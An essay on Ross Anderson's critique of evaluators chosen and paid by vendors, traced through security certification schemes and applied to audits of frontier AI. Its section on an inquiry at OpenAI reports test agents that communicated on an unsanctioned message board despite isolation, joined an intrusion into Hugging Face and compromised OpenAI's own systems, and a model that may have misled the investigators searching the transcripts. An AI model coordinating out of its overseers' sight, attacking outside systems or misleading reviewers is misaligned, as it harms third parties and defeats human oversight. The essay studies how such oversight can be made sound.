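# Ross Anderson's critique of evaluators paid by vendors, and its application to AI audits

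## How security certification works, and how vendors came to pay for it

Security certification vouches for a product to people who cannot check it themselves. A laboratory tests a lock, a smartcard or an operating system against a written standard, and if the product passes, its maker can show the certificate to buyers, insurers and courts. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued for about twenty years that such schemes fail when the maker picks and pays the laboratory. Anyone who wants outside checks on AI models must now also decide who picks and pays the auditor.

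Anderson worked in aviation and banking before entering academia and became Professor of Security Engineering in 2003, according to the Cambridge department's notice of his death, written by a colleague (Beresford, 2024). He wrote the textbook *Security Engineering* and helped found security economics, the study of who gains and who loses when systems are insecure. Schneier's *In Memoriam* (2024) credits him with creating the field's workshop.

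### Why evaluation exists

In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson (2008) uses "evaluation" to mean assembling evidence that a system meets, or fails to meet, a stated target. Buyers need such evidence because they can't see most of what makes a product secure. *Computers at Risk* (1991), by a committee of the US National Research Council, compared computers to painted picnic tables, two of which may look identical although only one has treated timber under the paint. Similarly, a buyer can try out a login screen but can't tell from that how carefully the maker built the code behind it.

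The economist George Akerlof worked out what happens in such a market. Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, retell the example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and the other half are "lemons" worth $1,000, but only the sellers know which is which. At the average value of $1,500, nobody with a good car will sell unless they have to, so the price falls towards $1,000 and almost every car left on the market is a lemon. A certificate that buyers can trust prevents this, because it lets the seller of a good product prove its quality.

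Another problem is that often one party pays for protection and another suffers when it fails. A bank that buys card terminals has little reason to want them evaluated strictly if it can pass fraud losses on to its customers. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, calls these customers relying parties, the people at risk if someone breaks the product. Relying parties may be buyers, insurers or the general public.

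Anderson and Fuloria point out that the owners of industrial plant buy their own control systems and also bear the loss if a saboteur gets in. A certificate for those systems therefore only has to close the gap in knowledge between seller and buyer. In the bank's case, it also has to guard against a weak test that both seller and buyer might be content with.

### Three arrangements

Insurers have the most straightforward reason to test products, since they pay for fires and burglaries. The US insurance industry set up a joint laboratory in 1894 because it was alarmed at the fire risk from electric light bulbs. The laboratory became Underwriters' Laboratories and began approving security products in 1913. An evaluator there has a fixed amount of effort, perhaps two person-weeks, to look for flaws and write a report. The laboratory then approves the device, rejects it or demands changes.

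Even when a laboratory belongs to the people who bear the losses, its incentives are only roughly right, and it can test for the wrong thing. Anderson (2020) notes that these laboratories get much of their income from testing fees, and that their standards can lag behind burglars' methods. Standards for high-security locks required resistance to picking for a set time but did not mention "bumping", in which an intruder strikes a specially cut key so that the pins jump. Anderson and Fuloria thought the vendors had in effect written those standards, and tested against threats they could easily meet.

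The US government went further and did the evaluating itself. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, which set criteria for grading computer systems from C1, for basic access controls, up to A1, for designs backed by a formal mathematical proof. Evaluators from the National Security Agency (NSA), helped by a few federal contract research organisations, applied the criteria until 2000. The Trusted Product Evaluation Program's *Computer Security Evaluation FAQ, Version 2.1* (1998) describes the procedure. A vendor submitted a proposal, and the programme decided whether to accept it by considering whether defence and intelligence agencies were likely to buy the product and whether it could plausibly meet the criteria. About five evaluators then spent seven to ten days, usually at the vendor's site, checking that the documents and tests were ready. The evaluation itself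 came next, with an analysis of the design and a round of testing that included the evaluators' own tests. The NSA charged nothing, but preparing for an evaluation could be expensive for the vendor.

Vendors found these evaluators hard to please. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that IBM submitted RACF, a security product that an early draft of the criteria had named as an example of class C2, and received only a C1 in 1984, probably because RACF did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also required more design documentation for the lower classes than vendors thought reasonable, and vendors came to see the official interpretations of the criteria as opaque and one-sided. This is roughly what one would expect from evaluators who answer to the relying party.

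Anderson says that a typical evaluation by the NSA's centre took two or three years and that evaluated products were always obsolete, so the market stayed small and prices stayed high. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, a chapter of the 1991 report, supports much of this. The centre was finishing about five evaluations a year, often with staff who had little experience of complex systems, and newer technology had often superseded a product by the time it was rated. By October 1990 the centre had issued 20 ratings. Evaluations seem to have sped up by 1998, when the programme expected those for the lower classes to take about a year from the end of the preliminary review. Lipner, however, blames the shortage of highly rated systems largely on weak demand, and even agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available.

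The NSA's scheme was also closed to foreign vendors, and other countries set up their own. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom merged their criteria into the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which they first circulated in draft in 1990. Government laboratories kept the highest levels of evaluation. The rest went to commercial laboratories that the government licensed and the vendor paid.

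Anderson (2008) says the change to vendor payment was meant to save public money and promote a more competitive market. A shared scheme would also spare European defence contractors a separate certification in each country. Anderson calls vendor payment "a pernicious innovation" and says nobody had properly thought through its incentives. That is a critic's account, written well after the event, but the case for the change was serious at the time. The National Research Council thought it "critical" that vendors pay. It reasoned that a government budget could not grow to match demand, whereas fees would let the evaluator keep pace with the vendor's product cycle and finish as the product reached the market. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, concede that there were good economic reasons for turning to commercial laboratories.

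The council's plan would have made a non-profit foundation, free of vendor control and funded mainly by subscriptions, the only recognised source of evaluations for a given type of system. Vendors would have paid for their evaluations but, unlike under ITSEC, could not have chosen the evaluator. Anderson's own wording also shifted from payment towards control. In 2008 he complained that the vendor paid for the evaluation, and in 2020 that the vendor arranged it.

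| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who relies on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' laboratories | Insurers, through a laboratory of their own | Insurers, and manufacturers through testing fees | Insurers |
| Orange Book | The NSA, which assigns the evaluators | Taxpayers; vendors cover their own preparation | Government departments |
| ITSEC, below the highest levels | The vendor, from a list of licensed laboratories | The vendor | Governments and other buyers |

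### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

By the mid-1990s vendors were tired of separate evaluations in America, Canada and Europe, and defence budgets were shrinking. The governments agreed on a single standard, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work on it in 1994 and 1995. They adopted the European model, in which vendors pay for evaluation. The NSA was already planning to hand evaluations in its lower classes to accredited laboratories that would charge vendors a fee.

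Suppose a company makes a smartcard for signing documents electronically. It starts from a protection profile, a document that states the security requirements for a class of products. A profile lists threats (such as an attacker feeding the card corrupt set-up data), assumptions about how people will run the system, and objectives that the product must meet. Tables match each threat to the objectives that counter it. Anyone may write a profile and have a laboratory evaluate it, and by 2007 there were 26 for smartcards alone.

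The company next writes a security target, which applies the profile to its own card. An evaluator can check that the target faithfully refines the profile.

The company then chooses a laboratory. It can approach several and take the one whose terms it likes best. In Britain, these laboratories were private firms called commercial licensed evaluation facilities, or CLEFs, licensed by the national authority. A country's national authority is typically the defensive arm of its signals intelligence agency.

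The laboratory examines the card at a stated evaluation assurance level (EAL). The levels run from EAL1, which requires only functional testing, to EAL7, which requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. Commercial products usually reach EAL4 at most. Of 1,472 certified products in 2020, Anderson counted 85 at EAL6 or above. Many smartcards are rated "EAL4+", which means EAL4 with one or more requirements from a higher level.

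Finally the laboratory writes a report, and the national authority issues the certificate based on it. Other participating countries are supposed to recognise the certificate, though any of them may refuse on grounds of national security. Certification is the government's check on a laboratory that the vendor has hired, but it can be skipped. Murdoch and colleagues describe card terminals in British shops that a licensed laboratory had evaluated but no government body had certified. The banks' trade association called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", and the researchers could not find out the laboratory's name or the contents of its report.

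Anderson (2020) estimates that a start-up selling hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant processors in which banks keep their keys, would need several million euros and several years to get its product certified. Delays in evaluation were part of the justification for having vendors pay, but vendor payment does not seem to have ended them, at least for newcomers.

### What a certificate covers

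A certificate covers the claims in the security target, for the configuration that the laboratory examined. The assurance level describes how thoroughly the evaluators examined the product, so a product can earn a high level against weak requirements. Anderson (2008) compares three profiles that specify the same assurance level, EAL4+. The German government's profile for doctors' and nurses' cards covers physical tampering, power analysis and other threats in detail. A smartcard industry profile deals largely with keeping the chip's design confidential, although most real attacks on smartcards did not require knowledge of the design. The profile for cash dispensers contains no security policy.

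The standard does not cover the strength of cryptographic algorithms, the administrative procedures around a product or, in practice, whether people can use it safely. Evaluators typically examined Windows as a workstation with no network connection or removable media, and its monthly security patches were out of scope.

The signing card shows how large the gap can be. The card may protect its secret key perfectly, but it has no screen and will sign whatever a virus on the owner's computer sends it. Profile writers left the computer out because securing it was too hard. A similar gap appeared under FIPS 140, a US scheme for cryptographic hardware in which vendors also choose and pay the laboratory. IBM's 4758 security module earned the highest rating for its tamper-resistant casing and core software, but the evaluation did not cover the program that controlled the banks' keys. Researchers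 found a way to extract the keys through that program without touching the casing.

Murdoch and colleagues explain the difficulty using a distinction from a 1970 report for the Department of Defense. Design certification establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended. Installation certification establishes that they are present and working where the product is used, and that suitable procedures and people support them. The Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria provide only design certification, so changing who pays would not by itself provide installation certification.

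### The scheme since 2005

By 2005, some of the national authorities that ran the scheme were questioning the process. Independent researchers had begun finding many flaws in commercial products, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. Audrey Dale, the NSA official who ran the American scheme, acknowledged vendors' frustration in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) and described the aim as "trying to meet in the middle".

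From 2015 the member countries tried collaborative protection profiles. Firms in an industry would agree on one profile for each class of product, with advice from governments and academics, and drop the assurance levels. This was meant to stop companies from using profiles against their competitors. Anderson thought the change instead completed the vendors' capture of the system outside Europe, and gave the example of certified "secure" fax machines that did not encrypt faxes.

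Britain had pushed for these profiles, but by 2017 its government had concluded that the Common Criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, withdrew as a sponsor from 2019. It stopped licensing CLEFs and approving certificates, although British organisations may still use certificates from elsewhere. The government shifted its attention from products to how firms run their security. Its Cyber Essentials scheme covers only basic measures and relies on validated self-certification, which cost £300 in 2020.

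The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 put ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the head of a new certification framework meant to replace overlapping national schemes. Anderson (2020) described the plan while officials were still working out the details. At the "high" level, ENISA would take over supervision of the smartcards and similar devices that laboratories were then evaluating at EAL4 and above. The "substantial" level would involve some verification of a product's security functions. At the "basic" level, vendors would assess their own products, with no outside evaluator, and take responsibility for the result.

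## Anderson's argument, premise by premise

Anderson had made his case against vendor-paid evaluation by 2001, eighteen years before Britain stopped sponsoring the Common Criteria. He never numbered its steps, but they come down to five premises:

1. The vendor chooses among competing evaluators.
2. It prefers whichever one asks the fewest questions, charges least or finishes soonest.
3. Evaluators need the vendor's custom.
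4. Losing a licence is not a credible threat to a careless evaluator.
5. The relying party cannot tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

If all five premises hold, a strict laboratory loses business to a lax one and gains nothing in return. Vendors then shop around for evaluators, and laboratories lower their standards to compete for customers, which produces a race to the bottom.

### The argument from 2001 to 2020

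In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson called vendor payment the "critical perverse incentive". The paper's main evidence that security suffers when the party responsible for it does not bear the losses comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. This comparison supports the claim about who bears losses, but it is not evidence about who should pay evaluators.

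Anderson based his claims about evaluation itself on experience. He had been involved in about half a dozen disputes, and the Common Criteria approach had not proved satisfactory in any of them. In the first edition of *Security Engineering*, also from 2001, he complained that someone with solid evidence of a CLEF's incompetence had no usable way to get it struck off the list, and he predicted a race to the bottom as a result. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, from the 2008 edition, repeats that passage and adds more cases. Anderson also concedes there, "I only get called in when things go wrong". His disputes can therefore show that bad evaluations happen, and partly how they happen, but not how common they are.

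The 2020 edition is harsher. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes evaluations as "fundamentally broken" when the vendor pays one of several competing evaluators. Anderson is criticizing the combination of payment and competition, so his verdict does not apply to every fee that a vendor pays. He extends it to ISO 27001, a standard for how firms manage security, and remarks that almost all large breaches happen at firms certified under it. We can't conclude much from that without also knowing how many large firms are certified.

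### Why a bank may want a certificate more than security

Anderson also explains in the 2020 edition why the buyer may not object to a weak evaluation. Suppose Alice's company sells a product to Bob's bank and gets Charlie to certify it as secure. Dorothy, one of Bob's customers, defrauds another customer, Eve, and disappears. Eve sues Bob to get her money back.

Bob argues that he was not negligent, because he followed the standards of his industry. Charlie's approval strengthens this defence. If the court accepts it, Eve bears the loss, and the certificate has served as what Anderson calls a liability shield, protecting Bob even though the product failed.

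To illustrate Bob's incentives with invented figures, suppose such frauds cost £1 million a year and a better product would prevent them for an extra £200,000. If Bob has to refund his customers, he should buy the better product. If his customers bear the losses because of the certificate, the better product costs him £200,000 and saves him nothing. Alice then works only as hard as she must to satisfy Charlie, who competes with other certifiers for her business. Bob may be able to spot a weak evaluation, but he has no reason to complain about it.

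The example depends on courts treating a certificate as evidence of care. Murdoch and colleagues report from disputes they had worked on that banks ask courts and adjudicators to rely on certification, and often withhold the reports behind it. Customers then can't get an expert to look for gaps in the evaluation. Where a bank must refund its customers regardless of fault, the certificate would be much less useful as a defence.

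### When competition raises standards

A vendor does not always gain from an easy certifier. Lerner and Tirole, in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model the choice as a three-stage game. The owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, and certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with owners and care about quality for users. The certifier studies the offering and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the offering, but its endorsement persuades more users to adopt it or persuades them to pay more.

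A vendor's choice of laboratory depends largely on whether buyers can tell strict laboratories from lenient ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict laboratory would pass a product with probability 0.5 and a lenient one with probability 0.9. If buyers know which laboratory is strict, its pass might be worth £100,000 to the vendor and a lenient pass £40,000. The vendor can expect £50,000 from the strict laboratory and £36,000 from the lenient one, so it should choose the strict one. If buyers can't tell the laboratories apart, every pass has the same value, say £60,000. The vendor should then choose the lenient laboratory, where it can expect £54,000 rather than £30,000.

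Lerner and Tirole are less hostile to shopping for certifiers than Anderson is. In their model, owners of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, but regulation cannot improve on private choices when an offering is only mildly attractive. Anderson takes from the model a "principle of maximum complacency", which holds that owners usually seek one endorsement and resist pressure to improve the product. One exception he allows is charities that certify products as sustainable, which may compete on quality because they care more about the outcome than about the firms. Another is elite universities, which keep their standards up because students have little market power and enough employers pay extra for their graduates.

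According to Anderson and Fuloria, British schools choose among competing exam companies and enter pupils for the exams they think easiest. The government regulates these companies, so universities are reluctant to prefer one company's grades to another's. Official approval can thus make it harder to act on a difference in standards.

Mutual recognition may have had a similar effect under the Common Criteria. In Anderson's judgement, German evaluations were almost impossibly difficult by 2020, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. A German evaluation cost perhaps three times as much as a Hungarian one. He thought nobody inside the system could discuss these differences publicly without causing a diplomatic incident. Insiders could still allow for them when judging a certificate, and an unnamed GCHQ source told him that the agency gave each foreign certificate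 "precisely the weight it deserves", but most buyers don't know enough to do the same.

A buyer who sees a certificate may also not know whether other certifiers rejected the product first, because certifiers may keep the names of unsuccessful applicants secret. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) model this secrecy in *Fear of Rejection?*. One reason for it is that sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection.

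Competition among certifiers looks much safer when the relying party has knowledge and power. Anderson and Fuloria thought it reasonable for the owners of industrial plant to have several certifiers to choose from, since the owners bear the losses and can direct the certification process themselves. Shell, for example, had agreed to push for one firm's certification in its purchasing.

### The certified PIN pads

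Anderson's best-documented case concerns the terminals where shoppers type their PINs. For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. Its rules required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would be detected, take more than ten hours, or cost over $25,000. The researchers found that neither model met any of them.

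The card and the terminal exchanged card details and the PIN unencrypted. On the Ingenico, the researchers reached the data line with a bent paperclip, through a compartment at the back that users could open. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. Either tap captured enough data to make a fake magnetic-strip card and use it with the right PIN. They repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC, with the shop owner's consent, and captured a journalist's card details and PIN.

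A flaw in a certified product does not generally prove that the evaluator was careless. In Anderson's example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours finds about ten. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds about 100,000, and so has only a 10% chance of finding any particular bug the attacker found. Even an honest laboratory with a huge budget would miss most of the bugs. But missing a paperclip attack through an opening that the manufacturer provided is harder to excuse, because PIN taps were exactly what the evaluators were supposed to look for.

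The case still doesn't isolate vendor payment as the cause. Drimer and colleagues suspected that no cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements, so the laboratories may have faced an impossible task. The banks had also saved perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts by choosing cards that could not encrypt the PIN. Drimer and colleagues list vendor-funded evaluations among the causes, but Anderson and Fuloria write that APACS, the banks' trade association, sponsored the evaluations.

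On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers objected that manufacturers could pick laboratories that would "approve rather than improve" their terminals. The laboratories were still unnamed, so nobody outside the industry could check whether manufacturers had done this. APACS refused to withdraw the terminals and argued that tampering was harder than the researchers had described. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) wrote that recording and analysing transactions took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience in digital design.

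### GCHQ's reply

The researchers also wrote to GCHQ, which defended the Common Criteria in its reply. GCHQ accepted that competition could cause a race to the bottom without outside control, but said that in Britain the national accreditation service audited the laboratories and a single government certifier oversaw each evaluation submitted for certification. It argued that withdrawing a licence was a last resort, so the lack of withdrawals might equally mean that milder measures were working. It added that neither terminal had gone through certification.

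The terminals are therefore weak evidence about evaluations that a certifier has overseen. Drimer and colleagues answered that GCHQ had let the banks use the Common Criteria name anyway, so there was no penalty for skipping certification. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researchers show that Chip & PIN machines are vulnerable to attack*, GCHQ had also approved the protection profile that set the unrealistic target.

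Both sides based their arguments about licences on the lack of known withdrawals. Murdoch and colleagues knew of none by 2012, and Anderson wrote in 2020 that it had never happened, but this is as consistent with good supervision as with bad. Murdoch and colleagues also report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. This is the most direct support for the claim about evaluator shopping, though they name no laboratory and give no figures.

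The digital tachograph, which records lorry drivers' hours, is a better test of the threat to revoke a laboratory's licence. In the late 1990s the British and German governments objected that French proposals for the device were insecure. The French wrote a relaxed protection profile and sent it to a British CLEF, an army software company that, by Anderson's account, knew nothing about smartcards. The company approved it. Britain then had to accept the profile or undermine confidence in the whole scheme by challenging a laboratory it had licensed. It accepted the profile. A regulator that vouches for its laboratories damages its own scheme by exposing one of them, which makes the threat less believable.

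When doctors objected to Iceland's national health database on privacy grounds, its promoters responded by hiring a British evaluation laboratory (CLEF) to write a protection profile. Anderson says the profile restated the promoters' claims in Common Criteria jargon and left out flaws that critics had already discussed on Icelandic television. It specified passwords and audit trails but avoided the harder problem of stopping users from inferring facts about individual patients. Anderson had himself published criticisms of the database's security targets, and this account, like that of the tachograph, is his own.

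### Certified websites

The most systematic evidence comes from website privacy seals rather than security laboratories. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied about half a million popular websites, some of which had paid TRUSTe or its competitor BBBOnLine for a privacy seal. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for emails, installed downloads and checked for spam, spyware and other problems. He sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

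| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have fallen over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

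TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the seal could still attract worse sites than average. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor tested things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as how many emails a site sent, though visitors probably expected the seal to cover more than the rules did.

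Edelman's main finding is about which sites apply for a lax certificate. It does not show that certifiers lower their standards to compete, though the history of the two schemes hints that they may. BBBOnLine examined applicants more thoroughly than TRUSTe, issued only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years.

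### Whether vendor payment is the cause

TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000, but only TRUSTe's seal went disproportionately to bad sites. So vendor payment alone does not seem enough to make an evaluator fail. The insurers' laboratories also get much of their income from testing fees, but they belong to an industry that pays for fires and burglaries. Anderson grants that European smartcard evaluations, which vendors paid for, "were kept honest for a while" by an informal cartel of national intelligence agencies. Companies and countries later undermined it by gaming the system. He gives no measurements from before or after that change.

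Vendor payment isn't necessary for a biased evaluation, either. Britain's National Health Service agreed in the 1990s to encrypt its network, and GCHQ wanted it to use products with key escrow, which would give the authorities access to the keys. In trials, Danish software without escrow cost £3,000 and worked. A British defence contractor's escrow product cost £100,000 and produced nothing usable. A company with a CLEF licence then evaluated the trials and reported the reverse. Anderson did not know whether GCHQ had told the company what to write or the company had guessed what GCHQ wanted. If his account is right, the pressure came from the authority that licensed the company, and a different payer might have made no difference.

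Vendor payment seems most dangerous when the vendor can switch to another evaluator and the people a bad verdict would harm cannot object. Anderson's cases cannot show how much of the damage comes from payment alone, because none of them compares the same evaluators under different payment rules. A later experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did make that comparison.

### Hostile review

Anderson argues instead for having a system examined by people who gain from finding faults. He considers reviews by people who want the system to pass "essentially useless" by comparison. NASA hired contractors to check the code for manned space flight and paid them a bonus for every bug they found. Each contractor was a competitor of the company that had built the system. Honour can work as well as money. Sandia National Laboratories and the NSA competed to find faults in each other's designs for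 nuclear command and control, and IBM had two teams of cryptographers who tried to break each other's work.

Drimer and colleagues wanted to add a reward of this kind to official evaluations of equipment that the public has to rely on. Anyone who found and responsibly disclosed a vulnerability would receive $10,000 if the product had passed at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. The government certifier would pay, rather than the vendor or the laboratory. Careless evaluations would therefore cost the certifier money and give it a reason to discipline the laboratory.

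## Who chooses and pays for AI evaluations

Objections similar to Anderson's have come up in the debate over AI audits. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers have a financial reason to relax their standards if developers select and pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on industries with established auditors, such as corporate accounting. It calls for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the firms they audit.

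Others find the comparison with accounting reassuring, but fear of collapse restrains an auditor only if it expects someone to discover its mistakes. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of books, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's. That collapse came only after Enron's fraud had been exposed.

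### Who evaluates the models today

A developer that releases a new AI model usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model and the tests that informed the decision to release it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

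These figures depend on what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the count would miss outside work they did not cite. The count also can't show how thorough each evaluation was or whether a funder influenced the result.

In an internal evaluation, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator and decides what to publish. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest. A vendor-paid evaluator may therefore improve on the usual practice, unless its approval leads people to stop looking for problems.

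According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. When developers open their records, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, on terms the public rarely sees. They can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models. They probably know such contracts firsthand, though their employers might also benefit from wider demand for audits.

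The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, similar to those of the Common Criteria. At the lowest level, which the paper treats as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the techniques or organisation to do this.

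### What METR takes from developers

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies.

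METR has also become stricter about donations from these companies' staff. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees, within limits, but not from senior decision-makers. It now refuses any donation made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

METR does accept free use of AI companies' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and this can be worth a lot. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of free credits from a developer over three weeks. METR was slow to notice the theft, partly because its own experiments use so many credits, and partly because it wasn't paying for them and so had no natural limit on spending. An evaluator that had to buy this access would need a far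 larger budget or have to run fewer tests.

Access may matter more than payment. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first work with developers as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. An evaluator without such commitments depends on the developer to invite it back, even if donors pay all its salaries.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

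In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

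No regulator or other outside body appointed the investigators. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and worked at its offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free credits for its models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, writes that these credits paid for the inquiry. The credits covered the computing, but METR's donors presumably paid its staff. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price.

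The form of payment affected the evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search them. Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If they had been paid in cash, they could have paid to use another company's model instead, provided OpenAI let it read the transcripts.

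OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. They agreed to leave out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

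OpenAI also controlled access to the evidence. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it themselves. They couldn't query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI agreed from the start that the report could outline the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

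If those conclusions are wrong, Hugging Face and the agents' future targets could suffer most. OpenAI could also suffer if false reassurance led it to leave a fault uncorrected. METR and Redwood would mainly risk their reputations.

The investigators write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though the investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

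Readers disagreed about how much this matters. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the authors but argued that nobody should call the report independent, since their future access and free tokens depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later added 1,196 from a broader search for agents that used the message board. It also raised the investigators' rate limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

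A developer that wanted only an endorsement would probably not have done this, and the findings about the attack are unflattering. The restrictions on scope are harder to defend. Even an honest team could not have reported on safeguards or training under those terms, and a larger fee from a neutral source would not have changed that.

### Anderson's premises when no fee changes hands

Anderson's first premise only partly holds for voluntary evaluations. Developers choose their evaluators, but there are few to choose from. A developer that finds one evaluator too demanding may be more likely to test the model itself or offer a narrower contract than to look for a laxer evaluator. Narrowing the contract has much the same effect as shopping for a laxer evaluator, even if every evaluator is strict.

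The second premise, that vendors prefer easy evaluators, is plausible but lacks direct evidence for AI audits. System cards show which evaluators developers used, but not which ones they turned away.

The third premise needs the most adjustment. METR does not need developers' fees, so the threat of losing them can't influence it. But its donors want it to study unreleased models and private records, which only developers can provide. An evaluator that loses access may also find it harder to raise money. METR showed its post about the stolen credits to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes. There is nothing wrong with checking a draft with the companies it concerns, but it shows how closely METR works with them.

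Voluntary evaluators have no licence to lose, so the fourth premise holds trivially. Their main incentive to be careful is their reputation, which works only if the people who rely on their evaluations can tell careful work from careless work. Voluntary evaluation can do better on this point than the Common Criteria did. METR and Redwood described the limitations of their inquiry at length, so readers could see what it had left out. Customers couldn't do the same for the British card terminals, because the evaluation report was secret. Even so, readers of the OpenAI report must trust the investigators' word about the redactions, and most people who rely on its conclusions won't read a technical report closely enough to weigh them.

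### When the law requires an auditor

Compulsory audits would stop developers from declining an outside evaluation, but most current US proposals would let them choose the evaluator. The leading proposals use independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers. AI Frontiers says developers would typically select and pay the IVOs.

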